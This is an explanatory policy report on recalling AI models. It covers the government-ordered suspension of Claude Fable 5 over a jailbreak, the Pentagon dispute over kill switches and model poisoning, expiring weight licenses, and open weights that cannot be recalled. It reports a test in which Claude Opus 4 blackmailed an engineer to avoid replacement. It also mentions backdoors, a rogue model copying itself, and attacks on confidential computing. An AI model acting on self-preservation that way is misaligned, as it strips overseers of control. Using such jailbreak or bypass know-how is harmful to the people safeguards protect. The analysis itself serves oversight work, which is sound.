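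OpenAI's rollback of the April GPT-4o update may have restored a version with a milder form of the same sycophancy, since staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update. A milder fault was acceptable when the problem was flattery, but it would not be if the model could help with a biological weapon, so the developer would have to test the older version for that specific danger before moving anyone to it. Customers can reduce the risk by choosing another company's model as their fallback, although they then have to adapt their software to it.

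### Keeping the weights of retired models

A developer that retires a model stops serving it but can keep the weights in storage and load them again later. In 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for the long term, and it says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

Anthropic gives several reasons for limiting the effects of retirement. Some users value a particular model and don't want to switch. Researchers need old models to continue their studies and to compare them with newer ones. Retirement might also harm the models themselves, if they have interests that matter morally. Finally, a model might act against its developer to avoid being replaced. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic used for testing in 2025, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it. Preserving the weights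 might weaken a model's motive for such behavior, since retirement would no longer be permanent.

Stored weights are also useful after an emergency. Investigators can run the withdrawn model in isolation to reproduce the fault, then check whether the planned fallback has it too. If the developer has deleted the weights, investigators have only the logs to work from.

If a developer keeps a copy of a retired model, someone could steal it and put the model back into use. Storing a model can be safer than running it, because the developer can keep it encrypted and offline instead of loading it on many connected machines. But the developer has to protect the file for as long as it keeps it, and thieves would have the most reason to want a model that was withdrawn for being dangerous.

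## Recall through cloud platforms and the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Many companies buy access to a model from the cloud provider they already use, not from the model's developer. If the cloud provider runs the model, the developer has to ask it to stop. Who runs the model differs from platform to platform, even for the same model. In November 2026 the arrangements for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as follows:

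| Platform | Who runs Fable 5 | Who reviews customers' prompts for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed version | Google | Google keeps the data under its own rules |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Who can stop the model on each platform

On Bedrock, a developer delivers its model to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which copies the software into a "Model Deployment Account". According to AWS's *Data protection*, there is one such account per developer in every region where Bedrock operates. AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and developers cannot access them. A developer therefore cannot shut off its model on Bedrock itself.

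Google Cloud sells two versions of Claude. Google operates one, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* explains that Google also sets its rate limits and data rules. Customers send their requests to Google's endpoints, so Anthropic would have to ask Google to stop answering them. Anthropic manages the other version, and AWS has a similar product, Claude Platform on AWS, alongside Bedrock. A customer who says it uses "Claude on AWS" could mean either AWS product, and a withdrawal has to cover both products.

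Foundry works differently, because Anthropic operates the Claude models that Microsoft sells there. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure, but Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's. In June 2026, every Claude model on Foundry ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic described the arrangement as a commercial integration for billing and access. Microsoft classes Claude as a non-Microsoft product and lets Anthropic decide who gets Mythos.

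Foundry offers access to Fable 5, but Anthropic runs the model. Anthropic can therefore stop it without Microsoft's help, and Microsoft has no copy to run afterward. Some other companies' models on Foundry are different because Microsoft hosts them on infrastructure it manages itself.

### What the developer can see

A developer may also be unable to see what cloud customers do with its model. Before Fable 5, prompts and outputs on Bedrock stayed inside AWS and model developers never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). That privacy was one reason companies with strict legal departments chose Bedrock.

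For Fable 5, however, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS said that keeping the data lets Anthropic detect patterns of misuse that aren't visible in a single exchange. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock had lost its value as a neutral intermediary between customers and developers. Hospitals and European companies also faced new legal questions about sending data to Anthropic.

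That rule no longer applies. AWS still keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days, but its *Data retention* states that the content stays within AWS and that AWS does any human review itself. Automated systems check all traffic, and people may review what those systems flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers in a special enterprise program are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't answer AWS's questions.

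On Bedrock, AWS can both spot an attacker and cut the attacker off, which should save time. But Anthropic probably knows more than AWS does about how people misuse its models, and it depends on AWS to tell it what is happening. If an espionage group like GTG-1002 spread its work across Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google Cloud, no single company could see all of it. A ban on one platform would leave the group working on the other two until the companies compared records.

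### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

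Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials himself. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so the warning went against its commercial interests. Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative, because an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

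These are the main events in Eastern time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday, June 12, 1 pm | Officials reportedly give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control directive |
| 8:50 pm | A tracking site logs Anthropic's notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 pm | A tracking site logs AWS's notice about Bedrock |
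| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The account of the 90-minute warning comes from Anthropic's side. Axios attributes it to an Anthropic source and Nolan to a source familiar with the company, who may be the same person. The two sides disagree about what came before the warning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while Nolan's source said that nobody had told the company of a national security threat before then. Ninety minutes from 1 pm would have ended at 2:30 pm, but Anthropic kept the models up for hours after that and took them down only when it had a legal order.

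The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and at about 5:30 according to Axios. Only Axios gives the hour when users lost access. In Fortune, Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), written just after midnight, says Anthropic had disabled both models "late on Friday", and Nolan gives no time.

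The companies' notices fit that account. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that Anthropic posted a notice for its chat website and API at 00:50 UTC on June 13 (8:50 pm Eastern on June 12). Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) records AWS's notice at 01:26 UTC, about four hours after the directive. AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. AWS may have cut off access somewhat before or after it posted the notice.

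If Axios has the time right, access ended about four hours and forty minutes after the directive. Anthropic also had to read the legal order, decide how to comply and contact other companies, so the technical work may have taken only a small part of that time. Most of a day passed between Amazon's first call and the directive, so making the decision took longer than carrying it out.

No public log shows when the models were removed from Google Cloud and Foundry. They must have been removed from both, because Anthropic later promised to restore access there as well as on AWS. So a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, even when several companies sell it.

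Like Tay and Galactica, Fable 5 was so new that few customers can have built much on it. They could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect. But Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and the British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals had been using it.

Customers who had agreed to share their data with Anthropic still had that permission switched on after the model was withdrawn, and InfoQ advised them to reset it. In its notice, AWS described revoking access but didn't mention deleting anything. AWS had launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in Virginia and Stockholm, and it keeps a separate deployment account in each region, so deleting the model from Bedrock would have meant clearing more than one account.

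### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models.

Anthropic could not separate the users the order covered from those it didn't. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order covered a German engineer working in Texas but not an American working in Berlin, so the rough location given by an internet address was not enough. A payment card doesn't establish nationality either.

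The cloud platforms made this harder because a Bedrock account usually belongs to a company, and AWS may know the company well without knowing the citizenship of each employee who uses the account. O'Brien and colleagues' allowlist, which admits only named users, would have suited the order well, but a developer can't draw one up in an evening if nobody has collected that information.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. But it would have to collect identity documents from a huge number of innocent users, and a foreign attacker could still get access by borrowing or stealing an American's account.

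### The dispute over the danger

The government justified the order by citing the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration issued the order reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

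According to Nolan, Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If they were right, the jailbreak posed a much more immediate danger than a laboratory finding would. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. The company said on June 12 that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

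By June 30 Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and it added that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

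If those results are right, suspending Fable 5 did very little to stop anyone from using the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, agreed with the company. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

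The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. Officials seem to have worried more about the capabilities that the safeguards were meant to block. One of them told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A narrow jailbreak of such a model might lead to a broader one, and tests of what the jailbreak has produced so far can't rule that out. But Anthropic also expects every model to have some narrow jailbreaks, and if one is enough to justify a withdrawal, no model this capable could stay on the market.

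### The missing standard

No public rule set out how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic says that by that evening it had received only verbal evidence. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

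Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, made the same criticism more bluntly, calling the order "simply cartoonish". He could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. He had some reason for doubt, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, although Sacks denied that the two were connected. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. That would slow future withdrawals, since officials can't act on faults they don't know about.

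Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, was unsympathetic to Anthropic. He argued that a company that calls its product a munition in its press releases should expect a government to believe it eventually.

The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. A person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The official didn't explain how the government would measure that level, so a developer would have trouble knowing in advance whether its next model was covered.

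Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks the technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
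- Discoverability is how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score much higher for ease, if it consists of asking the model to read some code and fix it. The verdict would then depend on how much each criterion counts, which Anthropic had not decided when it published the proposal.

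The proposal is clearer about the most severe class of jailbreak, for which Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The proposal's example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a government that wants to act before any harm occurs would need a lower threshold.

### How the models came back

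Mythos 5 returned first, after the government approved access for a set of US organizations on June 26. This was easier to arrange for Mythos than for Fable because Anthropic had chosen Mythos's users individually. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

On July 1, after a suspension of nearly three weeks, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. Bove (2026) confirmed the return the same day in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* lists the API, Claude Code and other platforms that Anthropic controls as restored.

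Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. All three platforms offered Fable 5 again by November. Part of the delay on AWS and Google Cloud may have come from the custody arrangements, since both companies run their own copies and would have had to update and re-enable them. That doesn't explain the wait on Foundry, where Anthropic ran the model itself.

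To address the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier instead of retraining Fable 5. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for the behavior described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. O'Brien and colleagues would call this a capability restriction.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one technique that the developers already knew about when they trained the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new jailbreak. The classifier also blocks more harmless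 requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which may still answer them unless its own safeguards refuse. Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. This would do no harm if Anthropic was right that the answers were never dangerous. If the government was right, the fix protects against a user building on this technique to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities, but it may not prevent use of the technique itself.

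### If one of the companies had refused

Everyone who had to act in June did so. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it within hours, and Amazon, which had raised the alarm, had no reason to resist.

The suspension would have been much harder to carry out if Anthropic had refused. The order went to Anthropic, and AWS acted at Anthropic's request, according to AWS's notice. The government could have tried to order AWS and Google directly to stop running their copies, but the model would have kept running on Anthropic's own servers, which also supplied Foundry, until a court or the owners of the buildings intervened.

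If AWS had refused to suspend the model, Anthropic could still have closed its own API that evening, but it could not have entered the deployment accounts on Bedrock to stop the model there. It would have had to rely on its contract with Amazon or on a second government order. The bills that would require developers to keep a shutdown capability would not help much in this situation if they bound only the developer.

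As far as anyone has reported, no copies of the weights had been stolen or installed on customers' own systems, so there were no such copies outside the order's reach. Each platform that runs its own copy has to protect it, so selling a model through more clouds gives thieves more places to try to steal it.

Fable 5 answered people who had found a way around its safeguards, and it did nothing to avoid being switched off. A rogue model trying to copy itself to other machines would have had about a day to do so between Amazon's first call and the end of access.

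## Models running on a customer's own systems

Some organizations want to run a model on machines they control. A bank may have promised clients that their records never leave its systems, and an army may need a model on a network with no outside connection. Since the customer holds the weights, a recall requires the customer's cooperation or a technical limit that the developer built in before delivery.

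### What changes when the customer runs the machines

The developer's ability to stop a model depends on where it is installed. If the customer runs a licensed model in its own account at a cloud provider, the developer can't log in, but the provider can switch off the hardware once someone identifies the right machines. In a customer's own data center, the software may still connect to the developer for updates or billing, and that connection could carry a stop instruction. According to Mondaq, this kind of switch works only if the developer can reach the device and the user hasn't tampered with it. On an air-gapped network, which has no link to the outside, someone would have to bring in the stop instruction physically.

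Developers already supply models to run on customers' own systems. Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, hardware that customers can install on their own premises and run without any connection to Google. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon gets Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test it on prompts that resemble real work before approving it for use. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

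Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts either. Its commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker safeguard, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. If Claude Gov began producing faulty intelligence summaries, Anthropic would probably find out only if the Pentagon told it.

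### The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude

In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. The two sides argued partly about whether the company could switch Claude off during a war.

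The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behavior during military operations, and that the model might contain backdoors. On March 17 he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

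Michael based this partly on Anthropic's behavior. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. He also said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. But he didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use it questioned, and nothing in the government's record explained how the company could have disabled the model.

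The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the other case, asked whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered on April 22 that it could not manipulate Claude once the military had deployed it in classified networks, as Newsday (2026) reported. According to Axios, the company said it had no visibility into the deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch".

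Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, told the California court in a declaration that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change it, he said, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same testing and approval before the Pentagon uses it.

The government didn't rebut this evidence but changed its argument. In his second declaration, a week after his first, Michael dropped the claim about a shutdown and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). They said the danger was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden harmful behavior.

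Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She treated the company's lack of access as undisputed and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She also wrote that many defense suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, so this risk was not particular to Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. By then the government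 had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could theoretically push updates.

That ruling still stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, though Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

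The evidence that Anthropic has no off-switch comes from Anthropic itself, but the government had good reason to contest it and did not. The evidence applies only to national security systems. Anthropic can cut off ordinary customers, as it did with Fable 5 in June. A government agency may also be using a version that Anthropic can reach. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The evidence also covers only Anthropic's access, so a cloud company that runs the Pentagon's hardware may well be able to turn the model off.

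Anthropic's defense in court implies that if the company found a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but it could not stop the model.

### Why customers fear a remote stop

A developer has good reasons to want to be able to stop a model remotely. It hears from many customers, so it may notice a pattern that looks like a single odd error to each of them. A customer also has a motive to keep a faulty model running, because the customer would lose the service by stopping it, while the harm may fall on others. For example, if a utility's model sometimes misjudges how much load a power line can carry, the people who would lose power have no say in whether the utility switches the model off.

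But the same switch also puts anyone who depends on the model at risk. The developer may be wrong about the fault, or may use the switch as leverage in a contract dispute. The developer's government may order it to act, as happened with Fable 5. Mondaq notes that hosting a model in Britain doesn't protect a British customer if the supplier can still connect to the data center. An attacker who gained control of the switch could stop the model in every hospital that used it.

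Whether to shut a model down immediately depends on how much harm each hour of continued use could do compared with a sudden stop. A hospital can easily do without a model that drafts appointment letters. But if it relies on another model to warn nurses that patients are getting worse, a sudden stop could kill someone, and so could leaving a faulty version running. If a single switch stops both models, they can't be handled differently.

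The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also discourage developers from building a remote stop into products for the US government, because a company that can truthfully deny having one has an easier defense. National Law Review argues that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate a software provider a supply chain risk just because the provider can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same could happen to a cloud provider that threatens to shut off service over an unpaid bill. Both are lawyers' readings of how far the ruling might extend, and the court did not rule on either situation.

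### Letting the customer hold the switch

The customer can control the shutdown mechanism, which protects the customer from a developer's mistake or an outsider's order. The customer then has to do several jobs that the developer does for a hosted model.

To recall a model running on customers' own systems, the developer has to warn them, so it needs a record of who holds which version and whom to contact at any hour. A useful warning includes which versions are affected, how the fault appears and whether the previous version has it too. Customers also need a way to verify that a warning is genuine, because a forged one could disrupt a hospital by tricking it into shutting down a model it relies on.

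The customer also has to monitor the model, since the developer may see nothing. Someone on each shift needs the authority to stop it without waiting for a committee. If a control room's night manager has to find three executives first, the customer faces the same slow decision-making that delayed OpenAI's response in September, with fewer experts to call on.

A fallback makes that decision easier. Mondaq recommends working out what work would stop without the model, then preparing another supplier, older technology or a manual procedure. In its example, an accounting firm might manage for a few days without the AI agent that signs up new clients, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. On an air-gapped network, the fallback must already be inside the network, tested and approved. Staff should also practice by turning the main model off for a shift, because a manual procedure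 that nobody has used for two years may not work.

The federal ban on Anthropic gives some idea of how long customers take to stop using a model. The Office of Personnel Management announced on February 27, the day of Trump's order, that it had blocked Claude. At the Treasury, Anthropic's models were unavailable by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and told staff on March 2 to identify what depended on it and find alternatives. The department would have been better off identifying those dependencies before the emergency.

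The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and offered to help it move to another provider. The ban arose from a contract dispute, and the Pentagon might have moved faster if Claude had started giving false targets. Many of the civilian agencies were blocking a service that someone else ran, which is easier than removing a model from working military systems. Even so, six months is a long time to take to remove a product that the customer has called a threat.

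### Encrypted weights and expiring licenses

A developer can keep some control over a model on someone else's machine by encrypting the weights and withholding the key. Some recent processors support this through confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of the chip's memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia's H100 is one of them. A system built this way could work as follows:

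1. The developer delivers the encrypted weights. The file is useless without the key.
2. When the customer's machine starts, its processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a report, using a secret that the manufacturer put in the chip.
3. The developer's key server checks that the chip is genuine, that the software is the approved version and that the customer's license is valid.
4. The server sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open, and the machine decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

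The developer recalls the model by refusing to release the key again. This makes encrypted backups useless, including any the customer has forgotten. But a machine that already has the key can keep running the model until it restarts, which may not happen for months. The approved software therefore also needs an expiring license, and must stop the model if the license isn't renewed.

Suppose a license lasts 72 hours and the machine requests a new one every 24 hours. At 9 am on Tuesday it receives a license valid until 9 am on Friday, and at 10 am the developer decides to recall the model. When the machine requests another license at 9 am on Wednesday, the server refuses, and software designed to stop the model after a refusal does so, 23 hours after the decision. If the customer unplugs the network cable on Tuesday, the refusal never arrives, but the license still expires on Friday, 71 hours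 after the decision. The delay can't exceed 72 hours because the developer issues no new licenses after deciding on the recall.

A broken network connection has the same effect as the unplugged cable, because the machine can't distinguish an accidental break from a deliberate one. If the connection fails just after Tuesday's renewal, the customer has almost 72 hours to repair it. If it fails just before, the customer has only 48 hours, because the machine still has Monday's license, which expires on Thursday.

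In general, the longest delay equals the length of the license, and the model can always survive an outage as long as the license minus the time between renewals:

| Time between renewals | Length of license | Longest delay after the decision | Outage the model always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| 30 days, by courier | 37 days | 37 days | 7 days |

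The last row would suit an air-gapped site, where someone carries each license in by hand. A hospital that can't risk losing the model in a two-day outage has to accept that a recall may take more than two days. These delays include only the time it takes to carry out a recall.

An emergency override could let the hospital keep running the model past the expiry time, but it would also let the hospital ignore a recall. The developer could limit the override to a few days and have the machine log its use. The parties also need a plan in case the developer goes bankrupt and its license server shuts down. They could leave a spare signing key with a third party, but the third party could then keep a recalled model running.

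Confidential computing has known weaknesses when the customer owns the machine. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secrets from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. They also showed that someone with those secrets could defeat the checks for Nvidia's protected chips. The attack can't be carried out over the internet, but a customer has the physical access it requires. If anyone extracts the unencrypted weights, the license no longer controls that copy.

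Expiring licenses for the chips themselves are at an earlier stage. James Petrie proposed in 2024 that a firmware update could make AI chips stop working unless a regulator renewed their licenses. He expected existing chips could support this within about a year if they had certain common security features, but acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it. An expired license would stop everything running on the chip, so this is a poor way to recall one model from a hospital that uses the same chips for other work.

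An expiring license would also give a developer the power to shut a model down, which is what the Pentagon feared. If Claude had needed a new license from Anthropic every month, the company could not have told the courts that it was unable to shut the model down.

### Contracts that require a customer to stop

A developer with no technical control over a model can contractually require the customer to stop it after a warning. Ordinary suspension terms don't cover this. Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted by Mondaq, let the company suspend its services without liability if the law prohibits them, which Anthropic can do itself when it hosts the model. For an installed model, the contract has to oblige the customer to act, and it should set a deadline, such as four hours after a verified warning. It also has to cover backups, fine-tuned versions and copies the customer has passed to subcontractors.

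The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its model as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technologically or directly see how the military used the model.

Federal procurement rules already let the government, as the buyer, impose something close to a recall duty. A contractor whose contract includes these rules may have to find out where it uses a banned product, report this to the government and stop using the product on government work. The ban on Anthropic showed how hard it can be to identify the affected uses. National Law Review asks whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude but supports a defense contract only indirectly, or another company's software that includes Claude and is used throughout the contractor's business. Some contractors may find it easier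 to remove Anthropic's products entirely. A developer's recall clause would raise the same questions, so it should specify which uses it covers.

Checking that customers have complied is harder. Defense contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. A certificate takes little effort to provide, and a false one can expose the signer to a lawsuit, but an honest firm can sign one without knowing about a copy on a test server. An auditor can inspect the machines on the customer's list and look for unexplained use of processors elsewhere. Confidential computing could provide stronger evidence, because a chip can sign a report of what software it is running, but the report covers only that machine and can't rule out a copy somewhere else.

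The developer could make the customer more likely to comply with a recall by promising a free replacement model in the contract. If the customer still refuses, the developer can sue, but a court may take weeks to act while the model keeps running. If the model runs on a classified network, the developer's auditors would need the customer's permission even to enter the building.

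## Why open weights cannot be recalled, and what defenders can still do

A developer that publishes a model's weights can delete its own posting and ask others to delete their copies, but it has no way to make them. It usually doesn't know who has downloaded the weights or what those people have done with them since. By contrast, a developer that installs a model at a bank knows who has the copy and can use the contract to demand that the bank stop running it.

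OpenAI acknowledged this when it released two open-weight language models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could retrain the models to do harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

### From one file to thousands of copies

Suppose a developer posts a model on Hugging Face. Within hours, people have saved the files to their own machines. Some post copies, called mirrors, under their own accounts. Others share the files through BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central server holds it. Over the next few weeks, hobbyists compress the model to run on smaller computers, and companies train it further on legal documents or medical notes. They post the results under new names.

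In the third week, the developer discovers that the model reliably helps with making a nerve agent, and deletes the posting. But the mirrors stay up until someone finds them and persuades each host to remove them, the BitTorrent copies keep circulating, and the saved files still work. The derivative models probably still contain the dangerous knowledge, because training a model on legal documents does little to remove what it has learned about chemistry.

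*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it had no way to reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, which has had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That figure overstates the number of people with a copy, since one company's automated systems may download the same files many times, but with so many downloads nobody could list everyone to contact.

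Even finding the public copies is difficult. A website can recognize an exact copy by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, so this check misses every compressed or retrained version. Developers can try to embed a hidden identifier in the weights. It might survive some changes, but a determined person may be able to remove it. Casper and colleagues list tracing models and their descendants among the field's unsolved technical problems.

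### What a corrected version can reach

The developer could instead post a corrected model under the same name. Software that loads models from Hugging Face normally fetches the current version, so some users would get the correction the next time their program checked for updates. Users who had pinned an earlier version or saved the files wouldn't get it, and the developer can't shut down their version as it eventually could with an API.

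Releasing a corrected version works best for faults that users want fixed. If a model sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a clinic will gladly install the new version once it hears about the problem. The developer therefore has to publicize the fault, and anyone who has built a derivative has to repeat their modifications on the corrected model. But someone who downloaded the model to write malware would rather keep whichever version does that best.

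Changing the license has a similar effect. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, held a workshop with GitHub in April 2024 on managing open models. Its report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, suggests that developers plan for when to stop hosting a model or tighten its license. A stricter license could persuade law-abiding companies to stop using new versions. But OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license, which grants permanent rights to the version a user already has.

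Licenses also do little to stop people who ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited.

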